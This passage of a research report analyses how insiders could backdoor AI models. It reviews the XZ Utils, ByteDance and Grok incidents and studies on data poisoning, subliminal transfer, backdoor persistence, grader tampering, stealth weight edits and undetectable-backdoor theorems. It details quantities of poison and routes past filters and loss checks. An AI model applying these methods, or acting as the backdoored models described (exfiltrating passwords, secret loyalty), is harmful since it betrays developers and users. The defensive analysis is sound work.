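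The attack came in February 2024, nearly 28 months after the first patch. Tan hid the malicious code among test files, which reviewers had little reason to read closely. The released package also included a component that was not in the public source code. On affected machines, the backdoor let its owner run any command without a password, through the program that administrators use to log in remotely.

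Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found it by accident on 28 March, about five weeks later. He had noticed that remote logins on a test system used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than they should. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that the code had reached some test versions of Linux and one regularly updated release, apparently without anyone having used it.

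Freund found the backdoor by luck, but there had been an earlier warning. On 4 March, a tool that checks how programs use memory started to report errors at the point where the backdoor began. Tan gave a false explanation, then supplied a new version in which the errors were gone. Similarly, the ByteDance colleagues say that Tian joined the search for the faults. Unlike almost any outside hacker, a trusted insider can be the person whom others ask to explain a strange result.

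Tan's campaign resembles the planting of an employee. Tan seems to have intended harm from early on, did real work for a long time, and used the trust this earned to gain the right to approve and release changes. The people who vouched for Tan acted like false references. Like North Korea's remote workers, Tan never had to meet anyone in person.

Infiltrating an AI company would be harder than infiltrating Collin's project in some ways and easier in another. Collin was one tired volunteer, with no personnel department and no means of checking who Tan was. An AI company can have many people working on the same training run and can control what each of them has access to. Applicants also have to pass interviews, and they can be sued or prosecuted if they gave their real names. However, a company may give a new engineer useful access within days, while Tan took more than a year to earn it.

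Freund measured a slow login and traced the delay to particular instructions in the program. A tampered model might give no such clue, because a backdoor in its weights adds no extra step to the calculation and so need not slow the model. Outsiders like Freund also can't access the weights of a closed model. After he raised the alarm, Debian, one of the affected Linux projects, went back to an older version the same day. An AI company could also go back to an older checkpoint if it knew which one was clean.

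### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Case | Motive | Access | Time to discovery | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, 2024 | Resentment over resources, according to the company; protest at a colleague's conduct, according to Tian | Intern on a shared training cluster | Up to two months on the company's dates; over four on the colleagues' | Failing runs, then an altered file on one machine |
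| Grok, February 2025 | Unknown | Employee able to edit the prompt | Short, but exact time unclear | Users read the prompt |
| Grok, May 2025 | Unknown | Someone able to get round prompt review | Hours | Users saw off-topic replies |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | Unknown | Maintainer with release rights | About five weeks after the code went in | An engineer investigated slow logins |

In every one of these cases, the first alarm came from people who noticed something behaving oddly, not from an approval rule or a scan for tampering. In three of the four cases, the problem was obvious once the right person looked. How fast people found the cause depended on how directly they could see what had changed. Grok's users could read its replies and its prompt within hours. ByteDance's engineers could see only that a training run was going wrong, which can have dozens of innocent causes, and they took weeks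 or months to find the cause even though many of them were looking.

None of the cases shows a state altering a model through an employee. Many people reasonably suspect a government was behind the XZ backdoor because of the patience and skill involved, but nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, and XZ Utils is not a model. The two cases that involve models have no known link to a state, and the explanations offered for the ByteDance case concern a quarrel inside one team.

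They do establish that fairly junior access can be enough. The TrojAI programme's final report (Reese et al., January 2026) draws that conclusion from the ByteDance case, while noting how little information about it was available. The report predates the colleagues' longer account, which strengthens the point if it is accurate.

### How much does the lack of a known case prove?

Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers used outside research, but that this does not guarantee safety. The programme's researchers ran their detection methods on models from public collections and found no coordinated attack. This is some evidence about openly shared models, but little about the leading companies' closed models, which were not in those collections.

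The absence of publicly known cases is stronger evidence that none have happened if the public would probably have heard of one. Suppose each case has a probability *d* of being both discovered and made public. If *n* cases have happened independently, the chance that the public has heard of none of them is (1 − *d*)ⁿ. For five cases, that chance is about 3 in 10,000 if *d* is 80%, so hearing of none would practically rule out five cases. If *d* is 10%, the chance is 59%, and someone who had thought five cases and no cases equally likely would lower their probability of five cases only from 50% to about 37%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the dispute is really about how likely a case is to be discovered and made public.

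For a planted behaviour, *d* is probably low. The known insiders left symptoms. Tian allegedly aimed to make training fail, which is easy to notice, whereas a state that planted a backdoor would want nothing to look wrong. The known cases are a biased sample of noisy, careless or unlucky attempts, so they are a poor guide to what a professional attempt would look like.

Companies may also discover an incident without making it public. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 but confirmed it publicly only in October, after rumours had spread. A company that found a planted behaviour before release would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and might have legal ones too. OpenAI, for example, delayed dismissing Alfozan to avoid disturbing the FBI's investigation. The change to Grok's prompt was an exception because the public saw its effect before xAI said anything.

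The lack of public cases is stronger evidence against crude sabotage, which routine monitoring tends to show, than against subtler tampering. A state that repeatedly wrecked training runs would probably have caused leaks, firings or lawsuits by now. The lack of cases is also stronger evidence for older models than for new ones. Secrets come out through defectors, court cases and foreign intelligence services, as happened at Twitter, but this takes time. If a state tampered with a model in 2026, there have been only months for the tampering to be exposed.

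If public reports would be absent whether or not a state had tampered with a model, their absence isn't evidence of tampering either. The case for taking the threat seriously has to rest on whether states want to tamper with models, whether their people can get the necessary access, and whether the change would work and stay hidden.

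## How could an insider corrupt the training data, and how little would be enough?

An employee can put poisoned text directly into an AI company's training data, while an outsider can publish it where the company's crawlers will collect it. The amount needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn. In published experiments, a few hundred documents planted a very simple backdoor, but behaviour that a state might find useful took far more.

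### Poisoning from outside and from inside

Most of what an outsider publishes never reaches a model. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much does, using comments on public web pages. Graf and colleagues found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from a recent web crawl. To avoid disturbing real websites, they replaced the comments in saved copies with their own text. The software that extracts text from web pages kept the planted comment 71.9% of the time, and the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training dataset, let through 5.5% of the remaining pages. Together, these figures mean that about 0.13% of the pages an outsider tried would carry a planted comment into the final dataset. Getting 250 such documents into the dataset would take roughly 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues think automated posting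 could manage.

The outsider also can't find out which pages survived. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach "spray and pray", though they believe it has worked at least once. They report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, and that training on this text let users get around the safety rules of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Their source is an account Pliny co-wrote.

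An insider can avoid much of this uncertainty, depending on the job. An engineer who runs a crawler still has to get data past the filters, but may be able to look up what survived. Someone who assembles the final mix can add data after filtering. Data can also arrive under a trusted label, for example as part of a licensed collection, which a company has less reason to filter strictly.

An insider could hide a document most easily in pre-training text, because nobody can read trillions of tokens. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so each example has more influence on the model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples were enough to make an older model treat arbitrary words as negative.

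Preference data records which of two answers a rater liked better, and developers use it to train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. An insider could corrupt this data by giving false ratings, without writing or changing any answers. Honest raters disagree often enough that one odd rating is weak evidence of tampering. Souly and colleagues review several experiments in which researchers planted backdoors through preference data.

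One person can affect a whole model-generated dataset by changing the instructions given to the model that writes it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, suggests extra caution with data that a company generates midway through a training run. An insider with access to the half-trained model might be able to produce poisoned examples that look innocent. The note recommends adding such data only if the company has tracked and vetted where it came from.

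### The 250-document experiment

Earlier work on poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 20 trillion tokens of pre-training data, that would mean 20 billion poisoned tokens. Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, tested whether the amount of poisoned data has to grow with the dataset.

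The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models trained on 260 billion tokens. The researchers also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double their standard amounts. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times.

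The planted documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it right after pre-training, without fine-tuning the model first. They measured perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, and counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. The increase passed 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack did not succeed with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

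A smaller set of experiments showed the same pattern for other behaviours. The researchers resumed training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German at a trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

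Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset the dilution. Clean text also doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the poisoned examples. If this continues to hold, adding clean data does not protect a model, and an insider's task gets no harder as datasets grow.

It is uncertain whether 250 documents could plant a complex behaviour in a frontier model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts the experiment's result but cautions that it does not prove this, because the researchers only made much smaller models produce gibberish. Nemotron 3 Ultra has over 40 times as many parameters as the largest model they tested. A state that wanted to influence or steal from users would have little use for gibberish, although it might be useful for sabotage.

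### Do harder behaviours need more poison?

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a behaviour that an intelligence service might want. An agent that operates a computer by typing commands was meant to download a program from the attacker's server and run it when it met the trigger. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, poisoning only this pre-training data, and then turned the models into agents with clean post-training.

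With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number that had been enough to cause gibberish, the largest agent produced the command for only 1.4% of the prompts that contained the trigger, in a single training run. The attack worked much better only when poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 short documents. The largest agent then produced the command for 10.5% of these prompts when the trigger was a rare string of characters and 92.7% when it was an ordinary-looking file path. The researchers counted a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the rate for a single attempt was lower.

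The harder behaviour needed far more poisoned data than gibberish did, but it became easier to plant as the models grew. With the file-path trigger, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. These models are tiny by 2026 standards. A frontier model might need fewer poisoned documents, or learn a behaviour that these models could not.

Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens for every model, so their experiment does not show whether a harder behaviour depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the data. If the share matters, an insider matching the experiment's 0.1% in a dataset of 20 trillion tokens would need 20 billion poisoned tokens, and somebody would probably ask where so much text had come from. If the number matters, the 100 million tokens used in the experiment would be only 0.0005% of that dataset.

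### How accurate would a filter have to be?

Banerjee and Aarne use the 250-document result to work out how good a filter would have to be. They assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens in total, are enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned tokens, the attacker has to submit about 287 million of them. That is 0.00029% of the training data for a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 100 trillion tokens in total. If the filter removes only 99%, the attacker has to submit about 29 million.

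An attacker who needs *N* documents in the dataset has to submit *N* / (1 − *r*), where *r* is the share of poisoned documents that the filter removes. The assumed document length makes little difference to the calculation. Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680 tokens rather than 1,150, which raises the total to 420 million tokens, still only 0.00042% of the data. It is more questionable to apply a result from models of up to 13 billion parameters to one nearly 400 times larger, and to treat gibberish output as a stand-in for behaviour more useful to an attacker.

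It also assumes that the filter catches or misses each document independently. If the poisoned documents resemble one another, the filter will probably catch nearly all of them or miss them all. An average catch rate of 99.9% could therefore include a few attacks that the filter misses entirely.

Graf and colleagues tested ordinary filters, which removed 94.5% of the pages with planted comments but also 92.8% of the pages with the original, harmless comments. The filters were built to throw out low-quality text and could hardly tell poison from anything else on the page. At a 94.5% removal rate, an attacker whose pages had reached the filters would have to submit about 18 times the number of documents needed, rather than 1,000 times. Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never removes clean data by mistake. If it wrongly removed 1% of their hypothetical dataset, the company would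 lose a trillion tokens of good text, so it has a reason not to make the filter too strict.

For an insider, the most important assumption is that all the data passes through the filter. Someone who can add documents after filtering needs only the original 250, about as much text as two or three novels. If just 1% of an insider's documents bypass the filter, and it removes 99.9% of the rest, the insider has to submit about 23,000 documents instead of 250,000. A perfect filter would raise that only to 25,000, so the company would gain more by making sure all the data is filtered than by improving the filter.

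One remedy is to run the filters again on the final dataset, immediately before training. This would catch crude additions, but not text written by someone who had studied the filters in order to evade them. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that separate teams work on different parts of the filtering, so that few people know all of it, though they acknowledge that this slows the work and may make the filters worse. They also suggest planting known bad samples to check that the filters still catch them. This would expose an insider who had weakened a filter, but not one who had bypassed it. A company would need provenance records to find data added that way.

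### What can filters and reviewers miss?

Filters catch obvious poison. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested two filters on a published set of poisoned examples that contained a strange trigger word. One compared word frequencies with those in normal data, and the other used a language model to judge each example. Both caught every poisoned example. Other research has produced poison that looks harmless even to a reader who suspects it.

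Cloud and colleagues described the first well-known case, which they named subliminal learning, in 2025. They told a model that it loved an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything but numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the same model on the rest. That copy often came to prefer the same animal, even though a person checking the dataset would have found nothing in it about animals.

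Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only when they fine-tuned with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a model whose teacher model favored wolves mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 13% without that prompt. Before fine-tuning, the figure was 9%.

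In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) consider the effect more general. They produced it with seven new kinds of task and cite a proof by Cloud and colleagues that one sufficiently small training step on a model's output always moves the student closer to that model. The proof covers only a single step and does not guarantee a trait strong enough to matter. The original effect also nearly vanished when the two models came from different families. This limit protects a company from outsiders more than from its own staff, since companies often train models on the output of closely related ones.

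The *Phantom Transfer* experiments removed that restriction. The researchers had a model with a hidden bias towards, say, the United Kingdom write short answers to ordinary questions. They deleted every answer that referred to the country or seemed to favour it, then fine-tuned other models on the rest. The bias passed between models from different companies. Neither filter caught more than 5.8% of the poisoned examples, even when the researchers told the judging model exactly how the attack worked and what its target was. The filters removed about the same proportion of clean examples by mistake.

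Paraphrasing every answer with another model did not reliably remove the effect either. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the UK as its favourite in 44% of answers after paraphrasing, compared with 50% when the researchers had only deleted a random tenth of the data. Some reductions were large, although Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. In the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrasing cut a preference for Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%.

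An insider would need a lot of this kind of poison. In the main experiments, every example in the fine-tuning set came from the biased model. When the researchers added clean data, the share of poisoned examples determined the effect, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This differs from the result for gibberish, probably because a general preference competes with every clean example, while a trigger never appears in clean data. A rater who contributes a few hundred answers could do little, but someone in charge of the model that writes a whole dataset could poison a large enough share. The researchers did not test reinforcement learning or longer answers, and did not formally check whether human reviewers would notice a pattern.

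Inductive backdoors, which Betley and colleagues reported in late 2025, are difficult to find because neither the trigger nor the behaviour has to appear in the training data. The model works out both by generalising from examples, so someone searching the dataset for the bad behaviour would find no instance of it. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) reports a related result for models that write flawed code when they infer that they are working alongside other AI agents. One model trained on a wide range of clues also wrote flawed code in response to five kinds of clue absent from its training data, in 98% of cases by one measure and 66% by another. A model trained on a narrower range did so in only 18.5% of cases. A company that found the poisoned examples might therefore still not know everything that triggers the behaviour.

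There is now some evidence that inductive backdoors and subliminal learning can be detected, although Banerjee and Aarne wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting either of these or *Phantom Transfer*. Draganov and colleagues' judging model caught all the poisoned examples in two datasets from the inductive-backdoor research, but only when they gave it a description of the attack, which a real defender would not have. But in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) recovered the hidden trait from subliminal datasets by searching for the prompt that best accounts for the data. Their method also worked on preference data in which the examples were real and only the choice of examples carried the trait.

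Egan and colleagues fine-tune one model separately on several datasets from the same source and compare how its weights change. The skills the model learns vary between datasets, but a hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way each time. The method found preferences for animals without any hint of what to look for, and the researchers could then suppress those preferences. It needs several varied datasets from one source, and it always returns some result, so a person still has to decide whether that result is a planted trait or something harmless. Both methods look for a pattern across many examples, so they may catch what someone reading examples one at a time would miss. Neither paper tests its method on a few hundred documents hidden among trillions of tokens.

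*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that traits in model-generated data rarely grow stronger when each model trains on the output of the one before. When the researchers repeated the few cases of growth with different random settings, most of the growth disappeared. An insider therefore could not count on a weak trait strengthening by itself over successive models.

### Does a planted behaviour survive later training?

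In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, fine-tuned backdoors into models, such as one that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The backdoors survived later safety training. Souly and colleagues note that survival was more likely in larger models, but Hubinger's team had not planted the backdoors during pre-training. Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through realistic post-training. When they continued pre-training on clean data, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

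Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured how well a backdoor in coding agents survives further training. The backdoor made an agent send a file of passwords to an attacker. They planted it in models of three sizes, then trained the models as a developer would, first on clean examples of software work and then with reinforcement learning.

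| Experiment | Model size | Before clean fine-tuning | After clean fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, planted by fine-tuning | 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| | 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| | 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |
| Hu, Hu and colleagues, planted in pre-training (file-path trigger, 0.1% poison) | 4 billion | Low | 92.0% | 92.7% |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of Zhan and colleagues' backdoor, and reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. A backdoor that works 7% of the time is still dangerous if an attacker can try many times. Also, nobody had tried to make the backdoor in this test durable.

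In the pre-training experiment, clean fine-tuning made the backdoor appear. The model had learned the association from documents but could not act as an agent until fine-tuning taught it how. A company that tested only the pre-trained model might have found almost nothing. The two experiments' percentages are not directly comparable, because Zhan and colleagues gave each model one attempt per prompt rather than 32. Still, the results suggest that companies cannot rely on post-training to clean up poisoned pre-training data.

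The type of behaviour seems to matter as well. Graf and colleagues used poison without a trigger to make models favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Larger models were harder to influence in this experiment, but easier in the one with agents. One possible explanation is that ordinary training conversations affect a model's general preferences but never include the trigger, so they do little to weaken its response to the trigger. The models also differed in size and training, and no experiment has yet separated these causes.

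Later training can also hide a behaviour without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, which can cause broad misbehaviour, and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model could then pass the standard test questions for this misbehaviour, but it still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original coding data.

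Mixing good and bad data from the start had a similar result. When insecure code made up 20% of the examples, the model gave bad answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 22.3% when the system prompt told it to format its answers as code. If the company's own clean data confines the misbehaviour to certain prompts, the misbehaviour becomes harder to notice, and an insider could create something like a backdoor without designing one.

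An insider who can reach the post-training data can also choose when to add poisoned examples. Examples added near the end of training go through few later stages, so the losses that Zhan and colleagues measured might hardly apply to them. This makes the last datasets before release more sensitive than their size suggests, and a company with limited time to check data would do well to check those first.

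## How could a fine-tuning run or a checkpoint be altered?

An insider could change a model by altering the code and settings that control training, the programs that score the model during reinforcement learning, or the files that hold the weights. Even a perfect data filter would miss these changes, because none of them requires adding bad examples to the training data.

### Training code, settings and graders

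Training code determines how the model learns from every example, so changing a few lines can affect the whole run. The simplest attack is sabotage. A badly chosen learning rate, or a fault in how the machines exchange results, can waste weeks of computing time, as ByteDance's engineers found.

An employee could also alter the training software. This software calculates a loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the desired output, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier attacks that added a malicious goal to this calculation. The model then learns the attacker's goal along with the company's, and an inspector who reads the stored dataset may find nothing wrong.

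An insider would need permission to change either the shared training code or the software installed on the machines. Research engineers need write access to the shared code for their daily work. The version history records each change to that code with a name and a date, and colleagues can read it. Code is also easier to check than training data because there is far less of it. A change to installed software leaves no such record, which would help explain the long search at ByteDance.

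In reinforcement learning, the grader that scores the model's attempts may be a program or another model. Anyone who can edit the grader can change which behavior training rewards. A single edit can affect millions of scores, while a dishonest human rater has to submit false ratings one at a time.

However, training can only reward behavior the model produces, so a corrupted grader would probably be better at strengthening a general tendency, such as recommending one supplier's products, than at teaching a rare and complicated act. This is an inference from how the method works, not an experimental result.

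Graders are also often faulty for innocent reasons. Models find ways to score well without doing the task, and engineers keep correcting the graders in response, so one odd edit is weak evidence of bad intent. The best evidence is the scored attempts, if the company keeps them. Someone outside the team can rescore a sample with a separate grader and investigate where the two graders disagree.

### An unapproved fine-tuning run

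An insider who can copy the weights and start jobs on the company's machines could fine-tune a copy in private. This gives more control than slipping examples into a shared dataset, because the insider chooses all the data and no colleague reviews it. *Sleeper Agents* created its backdoored models with the same control, as did Lamerton and Roger with their secretly loyal models.

Such a run would use too little computing power to be noticed in a large company's total usage. The computation needed to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. NVIDIA pre-trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, so fine-tuning it on 10 million would take about 0.00005% as much computation.

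The fine-tuning job itself is harder to hide, because a model with 550 billion parameters does not fit on one or two chips. Fine-tuning it would probably occupy dozens at once, if only briefly. The software that allocates chips normally records who started each job and when. But researchers run small experiments every day, so the record helps only if someone can tell which jobs the company approved.

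The file the run produces does not reach users on its own. To change the company's product, the insider has to get it accepted as a stage in the official training or replace the approved model with it. Either step gives the company a second chance to catch the change.

### Would the loss curve show a direct edit?

Someone who can overwrite a checkpoint could also change its weights directly, without any training. Banerjee and Aarne rank this below data poisoning because they think it is easy to detect. Their two examples are setting weights to zero and adding random noise to them. An inspector can see the zeros in the file. Noise makes the model worse at predicting text, so its loss rises sharply. Developers regularly save checkpoints and record each one's loss on text they kept out of training, so a sudden jump would stand out from the expected curve.

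This is convincing for crude damage, which affects almost everything the model does, but someone still has to look at the curve. Banerjee writes in his shorter version that he would not be surprised if developers skipped these checks because they were moving so fast. If the damage comes after the last recorded measurement, the curve will not show it until someone measures again.

The argument does not extend to small, targeted edits, because the loss is an average. Suppose a trigger appears in a share *q* of the test text, and the edit raises the loss there by Δ. The average then rises by *q* × Δ, plus any side effects the edit has on other text. A rare trigger may not appear in the test text, in which case *q* is zero and only the side effects could change the average.

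Published experiments suggest that these side effects can be very small. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes edits that changed how models with up to 8 billion parameters answered one chosen prompt. The edits required no retraining and no knowledge of the training data. Many could be made on a laptop, and the paper lists a "disgruntled employee" among the people who might make one.

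They also proved that the chance of a randomly chosen prompt setting off an edit is at most 2^(−(1+*n*)/2), where *n* measures how varied the model's internal representations of prompts are. If *n* were 20, at most about one prompt in 1,400 would set it off. If *n* were 40, the limit would be about one in 1.5 million, and testers using ordinary prompts would be very unlikely to find the edit.

In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave an inexpensive language model a written description of a backdoor and had it edit three open models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. The backdoor was meant to make the models label favourable reviews as negative when a certain symbol appeared. Across 18 attempts, the edited models mislabelled an average of 99.2% of favourable reviews when the symbol was present.

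The edited models' perplexity rose by 0.43%. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.0043. The average score on seven multiple-choice tests changed by 0.07 percentage points. Among the other ability tests, mathematics had the largest average fall, at 1.7 points, or 0.9 when the researchers also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. One successful edit changed 6,144 of a model's 1.24 billion weights, or 0.0005%.

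A rise of 0.0043 in the loss could pass for ordinary variation between two checkpoints in a run. It would be easier to see if someone measured the same checkpoint twice, since an unaltered file should give almost the same loss each time. A company that still had the original could compare the two files without measuring the loss. Their hashes would show that they differed, and a number-by-number comparison would show which weights had changed. This works only for files that ought to be identical. Weights change constantly during training, so, as Banerjee and Aarne note, there is no stable hash to check against.

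Liu and colleagues found one side effect that testers might notice: symbols similar to the trigger also caused some errors. For the worst of these symbols, the error rate rose by an average of 3.7 points on the kind of review used to make the edit, and by 9.9 points on film reviews when the edit was made with business reviews.

These results come from small models and simple behaviours. Nemotron 3 Ultra has about 180 times as many parameters as the largest model in that experiment, and flipping a one-word label is far simpler than serving a state's interests. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) reports less success, with only one of five AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, managing to plant a backdoor in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was among the four that failed, yet it did the editing for Liu and colleagues, so the set-up evidently matters a lot.

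Nobody has shown that a person or an AI could give a frontier model a broad secret loyalty by editing its weights directly. But Banerjee and Aarne rank direct edits low, which looks too optimistic for narrow backdoors because their reasoning covers only the crude damage in their examples.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

A backdoor that the loss curve misses may also escape a thorough inspection of the model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that for some models no practical inspection can find the backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change to it.

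Call the honestly trained model *h* and the backdoored one *h′*. An inspection is a procedure *D* that examines a model and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient *D*, the difference

|Pr[*D*(*h′*) = 1] − Pr[*D*(*h*) = 1]|

is negligible. In other words, the inspection raises the alarm about as often for a clean model as for a backdoored one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

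The theorem has two main versions, which differ in what the inspector can see. A black-box inspector can only send the model inputs and read its outputs, while a white-box inspector also sees every weight and all the training data (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026).

The black-box version applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The backdoored model checks each input for a digital signature and misbehaves only when it finds a valid one, which nobody can produce without the key. The guarantee fails against someone who can read the weights, because they could easily discover the signature check, as Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden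 in Latent Space*.

The white-box version is much stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to certain networks with a single hidden layer of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An inspector would have to solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to tell the altered numbers from unaltered ones. Cryptographers consider these problems hard enough to base new encryption standards on them. A second construction, for a slightly different network, relies on another problem that researchers believe is hard.

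For these networks, a company could check every line of code and every training example and still miss the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having someone other than the trainer supply the random numbers, or having several parties generate them together. An AI company could ensure that no single employee chooses the random starting weights for a run.

They also proved that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but further training leaves it unchanged. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of fine-tuning by the usual method. An AI company would probably notice, because its post-training team would find that the model had stopped learning. They left open whether the white-box backdoors can survive further training.

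Large language models fall outside the white-box theorem, since they have many layers and training normally changes all of them. Several later papers have tried to extend it:

| Work | Models covered | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Neural networks, including language models | The developer must scramble every model before release |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks | The first layer must stay random and untrained |
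| Choudhary and colleagues | Image classifiers | The proof compares the backdoored model with a noisy copy of the original |
| Eggen and colleagues | Image classifiers | The researchers conjecture undetectability but do not prove it |

Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, study the models closest to those that AI companies sell, but they describe their constructions as "purely theoretical". Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, agree that the scrambling is far from practical. In their own construction, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could barely tell the backdoored model from a clean one. They also report that someone without the key to the lattice-based backdoor from 2022 can manipulate the model more effectively than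 the person who holds it.

Of the two image-classifier papers, Eggen and colleagues assume that the inspector has no clean model for comparison, and the proof by Choudhary and colleagues does not use the original weights as its reference. Those assumptions are reasonable for a customer who downloads a finished model from a stranger. But a company investigating its own staff may have the checkpoint from just before the change, which it can compare with the altered one.

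An insider who can write to the weights may also be able to hide more than one who can only add data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on poisoned examples. It proves that if training can teach the model the rule for recognising triggers, the same training can teach that rule to a defender who has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, so an attacker can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with the proof.

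This limit does not apply to backdoors written directly into the weights or into the random numbers used in training. But Kaneko's result is about working out the trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists, and it requires the defender to already have representative examples of triggered inputs.

The 2022 theorem shows that no efficient inspection can work for every kind of model, so a company that wants a guarantee against backdoors also has to control how it produces the weights. The theorem does not show that someone could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of today's large language models.

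### Is it easier to swap the model?

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on data poisoning, argues that an attacker may not need to poison the training data. He describes three levels of protection. Under Plan C, a company audits its trained model but does not reliably prevent anyone from replacing the deployed model. Plan B adds reliable protection against replacement, and Plan A also adds a tamper-proof record of all the training data.

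Under Plan C, he thinks the easiest way to give users a secretly loyal model is probably to replace the audited model with a copy that has been fine-tuned or prompted to be loyal. The audit doesn't protect against this because it examined a different model. In January 2026 he suspected that this was the situation at the leading companies.

The argument is plausible because an attacker can test a substitute model before swapping it in, but cannot be sure that poisoned data will work. The change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 also shows that an unauthorised change can get past a company's review and reach users, although replacing a prompt is much easier than replacing a terabyte of weights.

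But Davidson only suspects this and gives no evidence about any company's release controls, and there are reasons to doubt that a swap would be easy. The insider needs permission to write to the storage that the servers load the model from, or to change which file they load. A researcher who can fine-tune a model may have neither permission. The substitute also has to match the original in everything users and engineers routinely observe, including speed and ordinary answers.

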